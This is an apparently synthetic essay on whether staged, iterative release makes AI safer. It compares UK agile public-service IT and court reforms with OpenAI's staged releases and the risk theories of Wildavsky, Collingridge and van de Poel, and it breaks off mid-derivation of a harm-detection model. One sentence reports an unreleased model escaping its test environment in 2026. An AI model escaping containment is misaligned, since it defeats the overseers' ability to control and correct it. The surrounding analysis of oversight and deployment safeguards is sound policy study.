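# Iterative deployment as a safety strategy for AI in high-stakes public institutions

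## Agile software, staged release and public services people cannot avoid

Iterative deployment means releasing a system in steps and using the results from each step to decide and shape the next. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI), including OpenAI, present it as a way to make powerful models safer, but the practice is older than their use of the term. British public bodies have built services for courts, benefits and farm payments in a similar way since about 2011, mostly under the name "agile", and auditors and evaluators have written at length about the results. These bodies are now adopting AI systems, so that record is a good place to look for evidence of how staged release affects the people who use their services.

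### One appeal form, built two ways

Waterfall development builds software in fixed stages, from requirements through design and testing to launch. Agile development builds it in short cycles, with feedback after each, instead of settling the whole design first. A group of programmers named agile and set out its principles in the *Agile Manifesto* of 2001, but engineers had worked in cycles long before that. The National Audit Office's *Governance for Agile delivery* (2012) cites the American X-15 hypersonic aircraft as an early case.

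Under waterfall, officials planning an online form for appealing against the refusal of a disability benefit would first write down everything the form must do. Designers would turn the list into screens, programmers would build the screens, testers would check them against the list, and the form would open to the whole country on one day. If it asked for the date of a decision letter that many applicants had thrown away, they would all first meet that question at launch, perhaps eighteen months after an official wrote it down. *Agile and government services*, the official introduction for civil servants, gives eighteen months as the time a waterfall team may spend on a service that no longer fits the policy or its users. An agile team would sketch the form in the first weeks, watch a dozen applicants get stuck at the date, and change the question. It would then build a version for one benefit,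 let a few hundred people use it, and add the rest cycle by cycle.

There is some evidence from industry that agile development finds faults sooner. Managers at British Airways told the National Audit Office that their software had as many bugs after the move to agile as before, but that their teams found and fixed them much earlier, so each did less damage. This account clearly describes how agile can limit harm, but it is weak evidence because the company was describing its own work and the auditors had picked companies that had won awards for agile or were well known for using it.

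If the form instead logs people out after twenty minutes, an applicant who types slowly because of painful hands can lose everything, give up and miss the deadline for appealing. The team sees an unfinished session, which looks the same as a visit from someone who was only curious. Releasing the form to a few hundred people limits how many applicants this can happen to, but somebody still has to find out that it happened.

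### Minimum products, early sites and ways back

The version of the form that handles one benefit is a minimum viable product (MVP), the simplest usable version of a product, which a team releases to test and improve it. If one tribunal office gets the form before the others, that office is an early adopter site, meaning a court, office or hospital that receives a new system before the national rollout. Adding more offices in steps is a staged rollout.

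Exit criteria are conditions, set in advance, that a release must meet before it goes further. For the appeal form, they might be that over six weeks no appeal goes missing between the website and the tribunal's case list, and that people who start online finish as often as people who start on paper. Setting them in advance matters because a team that has promised a national launch date and spent most of its budget will be tempted to read a middling result as a pass. Agile teams have a similar but narrower check called the "definition of done", a set of quality tests that the team and the business owner agree at the start of each cycle. It establishes whether a piece of work is finished, but not whether a court should depend on it.

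Rollback means withdrawing a release and returning to the earlier version. This may take minutes on a website, but a tribunal needs a stock of paper forms, staff who still know how to process them, and a way to transfer appeals already filed online. Even a perfect rollback restores only the service and does not help an applicant whose deadline has passed.

### Why government turned to agile

British departments adopted agile after years of trouble with large IT contracts. They had outsourced whole systems to big suppliers, and to compare bids they needed every requirement written down before work began. Waterfall suited this way of buying, according to *Assurance and approvals for agile delivery of digital services* (2026), the current guidance from the National Infrastructure and Service Transformation Authority (NISTA), which reviews major government projects. The resulting systems were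 inflexible and costly to change, and users tested them so late that a fault could mean expensive rework.

In July 2011 a committee of MPs called the government's reliance on large contractors, combined with its lack of in-house skills, a "recipe for rip-offs". The committee's chair cited sources who put government prices at seven to ten times the commercial rate, and added that the government did not collect the information needed to check (UK Parliament, *MPs publish report on Government and IT*, 2011). Ministers had already promised, in the March 2011 press release *Government to save millions on ICT*, to move from "big bang" systems by the same large suppliers to smaller, agile projects, with a pilot in every department. In May a senior Cabinet Office official told MPs that changing a whole national system on a single day was "doomed to failure in almost every situation". By October the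 government aimed to use agile in half of its major IT-enabled programmes by April 2013.

The reformers were concerned about money, delay and systems that people found hard to use. The risk they wanted to reduce was mainly that a project would fail. AI developers who call staged release a safety measure are instead claiming that it reduces harm to people outside the project, and the reasons that persuaded ministers in 2011 do little to support that claim.

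The National Audit Office's *Use of Agile in large-scale digital change programmes* (2022) concluded that neither agile nor waterfall is inherently better. It found most of agile's successes in small, fairly simple services and most of its failures in large programmes that had to connect with old systems. Agile also worked where everyone accepted that some quality problems could wait. The report's example is the furlough scheme, which paid wages during the COVID-19 pandemic. Tax officials built it very fast, without knowing how much fraud and error it would let through. The Treasury carried much of that risk, but in a court or a benefits office the risk may fall on the person waiting for a decision.

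### Discovery, alpha, beta and live

Agile is now compulsory for digital services in UK central government. The Government Digital Service (GDS), the team responsible for the GOV.UK website, published its manual for service teams in 2013, and its Service Standard came into force a year later. The manual divides the work into four phases.

Discovery typically lasts four to eight weeks, and the team builds nothing. It studies the people who will use the service, the law and the old technology. *How the discovery phase works* says the team may decide to stop there, and that doing so is not a failure. In alpha, which usually lasts six to eight weeks, the team tests its riskiest assumptions with rough prototypes that the public cannot use, and expects to throw the code away. *How the alpha phase works* gives the example of online voter registration, whose team used alpha to check whether it could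 connect with the systems of more than 400 local councils, since the service would have been useless otherwise.

Real users start using a service in beta. The team first invites a limited number of people (private beta) and later opens the service to anyone who needs it (public beta). *How the beta phase works* requires a team that is replacing an older service to keep the old one running until the new one goes live. The Scottish Government's *What beta is* explains that this overlap reduces the effect of any faults on users. It also makes rollback possible. Teams put a "beta" banner on the page, and the Government Digital Service's *Why and how we’re explaining ‘beta’ to users* (2014) explains that it marks a service that is not completely finished but does everything its designers intended. The banner informs people, but they have a choice only while the old service stays open.

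In the live phase the team goes on improving the service and the department can close the old one.

The assessments held at the end of alpha, before public beta and before live come closest to official exit criteria. GDS assesses services with more than 100,000 transactions a year, and departments assess their own smaller ones. A service that fails will not appear on GOV.UK, according to NISTA. The Department for Education's *Service assessments* explains that a team must also be assessed to get spending approval from the Cabinet Office. The assessments are less strict than they seem about who might be harmed. A team must fix the problems that its accessibility audit finds before public beta. For other obstacles that might shut people out, *How the live phase works* requires only that the team has dealt with them or has plans to, so a service can go live with a known obstacle still in place.

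The Government Digital Service's *Service assessments improvements life after live* (2020) points out that some problems come to light only in the live phase, because that is when users really start to rely on the service and departments switch off the old one. At the time, GDS had no planned contact with a team after its last assessment unless the team asked for more money. Faults that only full use can reveal were therefore likely to appear just as the old service disappeared and the outside assessors left. GDS's *Evolving the Service Standard for the future of public services* (2026) plans to move from assessment at set stages towards continuous improvement. That could close the gap after launch, or it could weaken the only points at which an outsider can stop a release. GDS has yet to settle how the new arrangements will work.

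### What makes an institution high-stakes

A high-stakes public institution, such as a court, benefits office or hospital, is a public body that people often cannot avoid using and whose errors can deprive them of liberty, income, family life or health. Staged release developed largely in commercial software, and these institutions lack several of the conditions that make it work there.

When a shopping app works badly, customers leave, and its maker sees the loss within days. A defendant cannot take the case to another court, and someone living on a disability benefit has no other provider. Usage figures are therefore a poor measure of a compulsory service's quality, because people have to keep using it even when it works badly. Errors in these services can also do more harm. A fault in a court record can keep a person in custody, and a late benefit payment can mean missed rent, while a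 fault in a shopping app may waste a customer's evening.

Many users of public services are ill, poor or without a lawyer. The designers of the GOV.UK phases remind teams that one person in five in the UK reports a permanent disability, and that a form asking for a permanent address can exclude homeless people. *HMCTS Reform Evaluation Thematic Report* (Pilling, Hepner and colleagues, 2026) found that people using the new online court services sometimes struggled to understand the information meant to help them, and that among vulnerable users this often lasted for the whole case. People who do not know what should happen next will find it hard to notice when it does not happen, let alone report it. Clerks, nurses and judges often notice faults on their behalf, but only if the faults show on the screens they use.

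Last, some errors cannot be undone. A court can correct its record of a hearing and a benefits office can pay arrears, but neither can give back a month someone spent in prison or the first year of a child's life that a parent missed.

Keeping the old system also harms people. Paper files go missing, and a long wait for a hearing does damage that may never appear in an incident log. A fair test has to compare the harms of a new system with those of the one it replaces.

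### The court reforms and their auditors

Much of the evidence comes from a reform programme that HM Courts and Tribunals Service (HMCTS) ran from 2016 to March 2025. HMCTS runs the courts in England and Wales and some tribunals across the UK. The programme aimed to replace paper with online services, hold more hearings by video and bring administration into fewer places. It comprised over 40 projects and cost about £1.3 billion. Its two main case management systems were the Common Platform, for criminal courts, and Core Case Data (CCD), for civil, family and tribunal cases. HMCTS was in effect using iterative deployment, on a scale that few public bodies have attempted. According to Pilling and colleagues, it built minimum viable products, tried them in early adopter courts, extended them to more sites and kept changing them after the national rollout.

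The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits UK public spending for Parliament, followed the programme through several reports, including *Progress on the courts and tribunals reform programme* (2023). These are value-for-money studies, which examine whether a public body made the best use of its resources to achieve what it intended. The *National Audit Act 1983* allows the head of the NAO to examine the "economy, efficiency and effectiveness" of a department's spending, but not to question the merits of its policy objectives. So an auditor may criticise how HMCTS rolled out a system, but not the government's aim of digitising the courts. A study takes between three months and a year. Most studies lead to a hearing before MPs on the Public Accounts Committee, and the government must respond to the committee's recommendations.

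Value for money and harm only partly overlap. The National Audit Office's *What is a value for money study?* (2016) lists the usual methods as financial analysis, management data, documents, interviews, surveys and comparison with other organisations. It does not list reopening individual cases to see whether a decision went wrong. An audit can therefore find errors that the agency or its staff recorded, but will tend to miss those that nobody recorded. An audit does not count the people a system hurt, and it cannot show how the system would have fared if HMCTS had built it differently.

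Audits are still among the best evidence available, because auditors are independent and can see documents that outsiders cannot. Together with internal investigations, user surveys, trials and incident reports, they can help show whether releasing a system in steps catches harms early, while they are few and someone can still repair them, or whether it subjects people to an untested system that they cannot refuse and whose harms nobody may notice. That question now concerns AI as much as court software.

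## The safety claims AI developers make for iterative deployment

OpenAI has defended releasing AI in steps since 2019, and other developers now do something similar with their riskiest models. The argument that this practice improves safety consists of five claims. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence for one may not support another. The online appeal form that logs people out after twenty minutes can illustrate all five.

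Detection is the claim that use reveals harms that tests miss. For example, real applicants filling in a benefits form may type slowly and run into a time limit that the testers never reached. Containment is the claim that harms appear while exposure is small, so the form logs out a few dozen applicants rather than thousands. Correction is the claim that developers fix what they find, in this case by extending the time limit. Adaptation is the claim that society and its institutions gain time to adjust. Advice charities, for instance, might learn how the form works before all their clients need it. Transfer is the claim that lessons from one system hold for the next, so the team avoids the same mistake on the form for another benefit. For an AI developer, the next system is a more capable model, which may fail in ways the old one did not.

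Most of this depends on noticing failures. If nobody notices the lost appeals, the team won't know there is a problem to correct, and starting with a small group protects everyone else only until the next stage.

### GPT-2, released in four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. It had trained this language model on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. It withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others and produce spam. Instead, it published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. In May it released a larger one and named the practice "staged release", which was meant to give people time to assess the models, discuss their implications for society and evaluate the effects of each stage.

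A third version followed in August and the full one in November. Between stages, outside researchers studied the models. A Cornell team found that 72 per cent of one group of readers thought GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though the GPT-2 articles were hand-picked. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's output, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

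OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, reasoning that readers found its text only slightly more credible than the August version's (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale) and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), it also cited the benefits it had observed. These reasons are defensible, but OpenAI arrived at them during the staged release, having set no criteria for moving from one stage to the next. In August it had said that a partner's findings or malicious use might change its plan, but it did not specify which findings or how much misuse.

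The lack of visible misuse does little to show that OpenAI would have detected misuse if it had occurred. People who downloaded GPT-2 could run it on their own machines, where the company could not watch them, and it acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. It also could not take back a version after releasing it. The stages limited how capable the public model was but did not limit how many people had it. A plan that keeps more control can also fail quickly. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and that someone leaked the model itself 12 days later.

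GPT-2's staged release better supports the claim about adaptation. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes the delay as giving time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust, and researchers did use the time. But competitors limit how much time a single developer can provide. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and other developers released larger ones before November.

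The 2021 work also proposes having a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, whereas OpenAI had chosen its own partners. The concern is that auditors who depend on a developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results.

### Misuse that OpenAI had not expected

From June 2020 OpenAI kept its new models on its own computers and let developers use them through an API, a way for one program to send requests to another. This allowed it to admit users gradually, monitor their use and cut off their access. GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2, began with a small invited group, much as a GOV.UK service does in private beta.

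This experience produced OpenAI's most concrete evidence for detection. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), Miles Brundage, Jan Leike and six colleagues reported that they had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, but then stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. They had also capped the length of the model's answers to make long misleading articles harder to produce, but a pilot showed that the cap had little effect on violations of their rules, and they came to think that short posts might be the greater danger. They added that academic benchmarks often failed to reflect the risks they met in practice.

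Deployment can therefore reveal harms that forecasts miss, at least when the people causing them are customers whose requests the developer can read. Other harms are harder to spot. If a chatbot gives someone the wrong deadline for an appeal, the log contains an ordinary question and a clear answer, with no obvious sign of the error. Brundage and colleagues did not estimate how much misuse they had missed, and they asked what kinds of incident they might still be failing to detect. They also admitted that they had been slow to deal with some misuse for which they had no clear policy.

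A year later the company turned this experience into a general principle, writing in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab". It had spent more than six months making its new model, GPT-4, safer before release, and it said that it released new systems gradually to "a steadily broadening group of people". It also said that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content, an improvement it had made mainly by using ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong. The company measured this improvement itself, and the method works only on errors that users recognise. A tenant asking about an eviction notice probably would not spot an invented precedent that a solicitor might catch.

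OpenAI made the adaptation claim in the same statement, writing that society must have time to adjust to more capable AI and that everyone the technology affects should have a significant say in its development. Its evidence was that people with first-hand experience of its tools had joined the discussion more effectively. That evidence leaves out people who never use the tools but live with decisions that others made with their help.

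OpenAI also made the case to governments. Before the Paris AI summit in February 2025, OpenAI (2025) listed iterative deployment among the foundations of its Preparedness Framework, the rules it uses to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

### Does today's model teach how to make the next one safe?

OpenAI made the most ambitious version of the argument in March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at all mental tasks, to arrive as a sudden leap. Developers could then prepare only by treating modest systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected a series of steadily more useful systems. If progress is continuous, it argued, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and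 deployment "aids rather than opposes safety".

Continuous progress does not guarantee that lessons from earlier models will transfer to later ones, because harm may not grow as smoothly as skill. A model might get slightly better each month at finding software flaws and do no damage until the month it can break into a hospital's network. Years of experience with the earlier versions would then be of limited help. OpenAI conceded part of this when it called insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

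In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, disputes the claim that AI progress is continuous. He counts GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning model o1 among the plausible jumps so far, and expects the most important ones to come. Such a jump in capability may stop old precautions from working and, at the same time, make their failure more dangerous. Developers who respond to exponential growth only once they can see its effects will respond too late. Mowshowitz still supported iterative deployment for the models of 2025, on condition that developers use it partly to work out when to stop.

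Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, raised a more practical difficulty in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said iterative deployment works best when a developer releases very often and changes little each time. But some of OpenAI's new systems could differ greatly from anything it had released before.

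OpenAI has since moved closer to these critics' position. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), it said that rigorous safety arguments for AI are hard to make because of "the emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability". If each level brings new complexity, lessons from the level below become less reliable.

Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, also objected to the 2025 statement's account of history. He had helped plan the GPT-2 release and insisted that it was already iterative deployment, because OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared lessons at each one. None of the company's caution, he said, rested on expecting a sudden leap. The 2019 announcements support his account. In them, OpenAI gave spam, impersonation and fake news as its reasons for holding back, and did not mention AGI.

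Brundage worried more about the burden of proof. If OpenAI now treats its caution in 2019 as excessive because nothing bad happened, anyone who urges delay in future will need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and without it the company will "just keep shipping". OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment, but its statement partly addresses this worry. In it, OpenAI recommends acting before risks fully materialise and accepts that some future models may be too dangerous for general release. Mowshowitz agrees with Brundage about the history, arguing that nobody knew in February 2019 that GPT-2 would prove harmless and that the concerns look silly only in hindsight.

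### Releases to trusted partners in 2026

The 2025 statement mentioned limiting risky models to trusted users as one option. Anthropic, a rival developer, did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and warned that such abilities would soon spread. Through Project Glasswing, it limited access to eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and over 40 other organisations. Anthropic wanted to give defenders "a head start" on fixing the vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable tool. It also published 244 pages about the model's abilities, its first such document for a model it was not selling generally, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

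OpenAI followed in May by offering vetted defenders of critical infrastructure GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its general model with fewer restrictions on security work. A source told Axios that it was roughly as capable as Mythos (*OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, 2026). OpenAI described the preview as part of "an iterative deployment process", with stronger verification of users, monitoring for misuse, limits on approved uses and feedback from partners.

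In December 2023, Google had similarly offered its Gemini Ultra model to selected customers, developers and safety experts before releasing it widely.

Anthropic has widened access slowly. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists an extension of Glasswing to about 150 new organisations, followed by two more models, Mythos 5 and 5.1, also restricted to vetted users. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, the public received the same model as Mythos 5.1 under the name Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1's safeguards decline high-risk requests or pass them to a different model. A developer can thus stage a release by model size (as with GPT-2), by number of users (as with GPT-3), or by how much it allows each group to do.

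The previews are a serious attempt at containment, and they make adaptation concrete, because specific organisations fix specific faults before a known threat spreads. But their participants have little in common with the users of a court. They agreed to take part, they employ experts who can recognise when the model goes wrong, and they can stop using it. A successful trial among Microsoft's security engineers is almost no evidence of how well a model would serve a benefit claimant who cannot tell that an answer is wrong. Developers also still choose the early users. The US government has intervened once, when export controls applied to Mythos 5 and Anthropic needed official approval to restore access, but nobody has set up the neutral board that researchers proposed in 2021.

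### Evidence before release

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ruled out deploying a model with "High" dangerous capabilities until the company had sufficiently reduced the risks. This resembles an exit criterion, but OpenAI's own leaders decide whether a model meets it, overseen by a board committee. The company's public position became stricter after the summer of 2026, when an unreleased model escaped its test environment and the company paused some training. "Confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace of AI progress," wrote its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Later in September, the company called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks.

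In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), OpenAI divided its safeguards into three stages. During research, it keeps models in closed environments. When its own staff begin to use a model, it tests whether the model behaves as intended and monitors it closely. Once outsiders have access, it guards against misuse and misbehaviour on a large scale. Staged release now begins inside the company, which should improve containment, but outsiders can see less of what happens there. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view as well as public releases.

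Twelve days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that all developers accept limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the limits would loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal left out where the first limit should lie, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, since a rule requiring evidence could stop a release. But until someone sets a threshold and an outsider checks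 compliance, the proposal shares the weakness of the GPT-2 stages.

On the same day, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment, and would in future wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

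Neither company has given up iterative deployment, but OpenAI's position in late 2026 is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of its 2025 formula. If developers must show that a model is safe enough before they train it further or release it, deployment can only supplement the evidence of its safety.

### Commercial motive and resilience

Some researchers already suspected OpenAI's motives when it withheld GPT-2, calling the decision a publicity stunt, while others called it a smart precaution (MIT Technology Review, 2019). More recent critics think the company releases systems too readily. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neural science, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like marketing and gave OpenAI an excuse to release systems without first testing them properly in isolation. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk,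 called the approach "reckless experimenting on the public". Leike, a co-author of the 2022 lessons, left OpenAI in 2024 and said safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mowshowitz thinks iterative deployment is primarily a business decision that the safety arguments of 2025 happened to support.

A profitable practice can still reduce harm. Brundage and colleagues observed in 2022 that customers much preferred models trained to follow their intentions, and that these models were also less likely to produce harmful answers. They conceded that safety and profit would not always coincide, because more powerful systems often take longer to evaluate. The profit motive matters most when the results of a stage are ambiguous and someone has to decide whether to continue, so there is good reason for that person to work for someone other than the developer.

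The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a more sympathetic argument for learning as one goes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that because AI's effects are deeply uncertain, policy should aim at resilience, which means making society better able to limit damage and recover from it, whatever form it takes. Jack Clark, who co-wrote OpenAI's post announcing GPT-2, has expressed similar doubts about prediction. Willison (2024) quotes him on how hard it is to use imagined future risks to justify policy in the present.

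This strengthens the adaptation claim but also makes it harder to satisfy. Extra time helps a tribunal only if the tribunal uses it to build safeguards, such as a working paper-based process or a quick way to reopen a decision. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a model's release from its adoption in safety-critical work, which they describe as slow. A court can therefore delay adopting a model even if the developer does not delay releasing it.

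### Products people choose and services they cannot avoid

OpenAI's evidence for detection and correction comes from products that people choose to use, namely ChatGPT and the applications that developers build through the API. In the 2023 statement, the example closest to a public service is a tutor and classroom assistant from Khan Academy, an educational non-profit. The containment claim is based on the invited users of GPT-3 and the security specialists of 2026. The adaptation claim is about society at large, and the transfer claim is about future models.

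In its statements of 2022, 2023 and 2025, OpenAI did not claim that a court, benefits office or hospital could safely learn by releasing AI to the people who depend on its services. Brundage and colleagues said they were not suggesting that their approach suited every developer or every AI system. A public body that borrows the argument has to make that case itself, and the hardest part is getting feedback from the people affected. When a court office uses AI to summarise case files, the clerk who uses it can report a bad summary to the supplier, but the defendant, who has most to lose from the mistake, may never see the summary.

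## Theory: when learning from use reduces harm

A public body that learns from use has to let some errors happen, and the people who depend on its services suffer from many of them. Scholars of risk debated when that is worthwhile decades before OpenAI released GPT-2. They mostly considered nuclear power, drugs and chemicals, so their arguments need testing against services that people cannot refuse.

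### The case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but argued that it usually does better to learn from errors and recover from them. He called the first strategy anticipation and the second resilience. The book's chapter "Anticipation versus Resilience" defines anticipation as control by a central authority that tries to predict dangers and stop them before they do damage, for example by banning the sale of certain drugs. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unexpected dangers after they appear, as a drug industry does when it develops new medicines for new diseases.

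Short (1990), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, sets out three premises behind this preference. The first is that people can never be certain what a new technology will do. The second is that safety and harm are "intertwined in the same acts and objects", so banning a risky thing also gives up the protection it would have offered. The third, which Wildavsky called the rule of sacrifice, is that a system stays stable as a whole only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. If these premises are right, a policy of allowing no harm also harms the people whom the banned technology would have helped. Wildavsky therefore wanted governments to judge risks by net benefit.

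Prevention also costs money. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter written soon after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, Wildavsky (1979) pointed out that proving a technology harmless means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another. The money spent on this is unavailable for dealing with dangers nobody imagined.

Wildavsky set limits on the strategy. People should sample the unknown "in small doses", and they must be able to recover from the errors. Where the slightest error could spread into catastrophe, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency*, people need to anticipate "difficulties from which we could not recover". Anticipation also works better when people know what will go wrong, when, and how and how much to respond, and then act on that knowledge. Wildavsky thought these conditions strict, but courts sometimes meet them. Officials know that a lost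 custody document can keep someone in a cell, and they can test for such losses with invented cases before launch. Even by Wildavsky's criteria, prevention is better for such faults.

The condition about recovery is harder to apply, because it depends on who has to recover. A court service may recover from a bad release that has done someone permanent harm. Wildavsky was mainly concerned with the recovery of the whole, and the rule of sacrifice allows some parts to fail for the sake of the whole. That may be tolerable when the parts are companies whose owners chose to take a risk, but it is much harder to defend when they are defendants. Short makes the related objection that Wildavsky adds up benefits and harms across society and, by his own admission, pays little attention to who gets which. Yet in the 1979 letter, Wildavsky wrote that the relevant question was who would bear what kind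 of risk.

Short also doubts that organisations learn from their errors as readily as Wildavsky assumed. Companies have short-term interests that can conflict with learning, and governments often cut corners and conceal information. He adds that many hazards that seem new are old ones that better monitoring has uncovered, and that governments had to set up some of that monitoring in advance. This is a strong point against relying on resilience alone, since a tribunal, for example, can't respond to lost appeals unless somebody decided beforehand to count them.

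Supporters of large public IT systems have another reason to be wary of borrowing from Wildavsky. He favoured decentralised experiments and a variety of energy sources, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it came to dominate the industry. A single national case management system exposes every court to the same fault, so his argument might well support keeping the paper forms.

### Early ignorance and late control

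Learning from errors also requires that somebody can still change the system once the errors appear. David Collingridge, who studied the social control of technology, argued that early on, when a technology is easy to change, people know too little about its harmful effects to justify controlling it, but "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote this passage from his 1980 book and argue that writers who cite this dilemma tend to neglect his remedies.

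Collingridge recommended choosing technologies whose errors people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody could know that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since less money would be lost if the decision proved wrong. He also wanted decision-makers to keep alternatives available and keep monitoring well-established technologies. He distrusted projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital spending and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle.

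The long and expensive HMCTS reforms have several of the features he distrusted. Staged rollout ought to help, because it allows a period of real use while the system is still fairly easy to change. But every stage also makes the system harder to change. Clerks learn the new screens and forget the old procedures, and eventually managers close the paper route. Evidence of harm has to arrive before the system becomes entrenched, and in courts and benefits offices it often arrives late. A wrong benefit decision may come to light only when a tribunal hears the appeal months later. If the rollout follows a fixed schedule, most offices could have the system by then. Exit criteria can prevent this if they delay the next stage until the evidence is available.

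Collingridge also thought that learning by trial and error required groups with different interests to share power, "each having a veto". Compulsory services rarely meet this requirement. Judges and suppliers have some influence over court software, while defendants and benefit claimants have almost none. Genus and Stirling note that he did not explain how to identify the people a technology affects, or how to give them influence over more powerful groups.

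### Conditions for an acceptable experiment

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft, went further in setting out what the people affected are owed. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), he calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Introducing such a technology is in effect an experiment on society. To work out when this is acceptable, he compared three codes for research on human beings, including the Nuremberg Code, with four principles of medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and act justly. He then adapted the results into 16 conditions for technology.

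Several of these conditions resemble good practice in staged release. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory and field tests. They should contain risks as far as reasonably possible, monitor what happens, scale up deliberately and be willing to stop. Someone must be clearly responsible for each task. Other conditions protect the people in the experiment, who should know about it, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. Organisers should exclude vulnerable people, give them extra protection or ensure that they particularly benefit. Any harm should be reversible, and victims of irreversible harm should receive compensation.

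The list leaves out individual consent. Two earlier writers on engineering ethics, Martin and Schinzinger, had proposed informed consent as the main test, but van de Poel found three problems with it. Organisers may be unable to identify everyone whom a technology will affect. Even if they could, each person could veto the technology, however large its benefit to everyone else. And people may be unable to make an informed choice because nobody yet knows the risks. He replaced individual consent with approval by democratically legitimate bodies. To stop a majority from sacrificing a few people, he added the rights to influence the experiment and to withdraw from it, along with the conditions on vulnerability, fair distribution and compensation.

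A court can obtain democratic approval fairly easily, perhaps too easily, since a parliamentary budget vote might count even if it took place years before anyone knew what the software would do. Letting people withdraw is much harder, whatever the law on consent may require. According to *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, a paper on biofuels, calling something an experiment suggests that its organisers can stop it or that people can leave. A defendant cannot leave a prosecution, and can at most ask for the old procedure while it still exists.

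The condition on vulnerable people creates a different difficulty. If an office leaves disabled applicants out of its pilot, it protects them for a few months but learns nothing about how the system will treat them. Many more disabled applicants then encounter the system at the national rollout. Including them in the pilot exposes them to its early errors. The best option is probably to include them and have a clerk check each of their cases by hand. This is expensive, but it protects them and helps the office notice faults.

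Van de Poel treats each condition as an obligation that a stronger moral reason can override. A court might have such a reason if its paper system were already losing evidence and the new system seemed likely to lose less. The court would still have to make that case openly, and monitoring and compensation would matter more because people would have no right to withdraw.

### A simple model of detection and delay

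Wildavsky, Collingridge and van de Poel all rely on feedback, which can be poor in public services. The political economist Charles Lindblom, who influenced Collingridge, argued that officials do better by "muddling through" in small steps than by attempting a comprehensive plan. *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks* adds that this kind of learning is less effective when feedback is sparse, delayed and incomplete. Learning as one goes has become a standard policy in natural resource management, but Doremus argues in *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* that agencies should use it only when it promises better results.

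A small model, which is an original illustration with hypothetical numbers, can show how much the quality of feedback matters. Suppose an office handles *n* cases a week and a fault in its software harms a proportion *p* of them. The detection probability, *d*, is the probability that somebody notices a given harm and reports it to a person who can act. After the first report, the office takes *L* weeks to fix the fault.

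If half of all harms lead to a report, it takes two harms on average to produce the first one, just as it takes two tosses of a coin on average to get a head. In general it takes 1/*d*. The fault then goes on harming *n* × *p* people a week for *L* weeks, which gives:

expected harms ≈ 1/*d* + *n*·*p*·*L*

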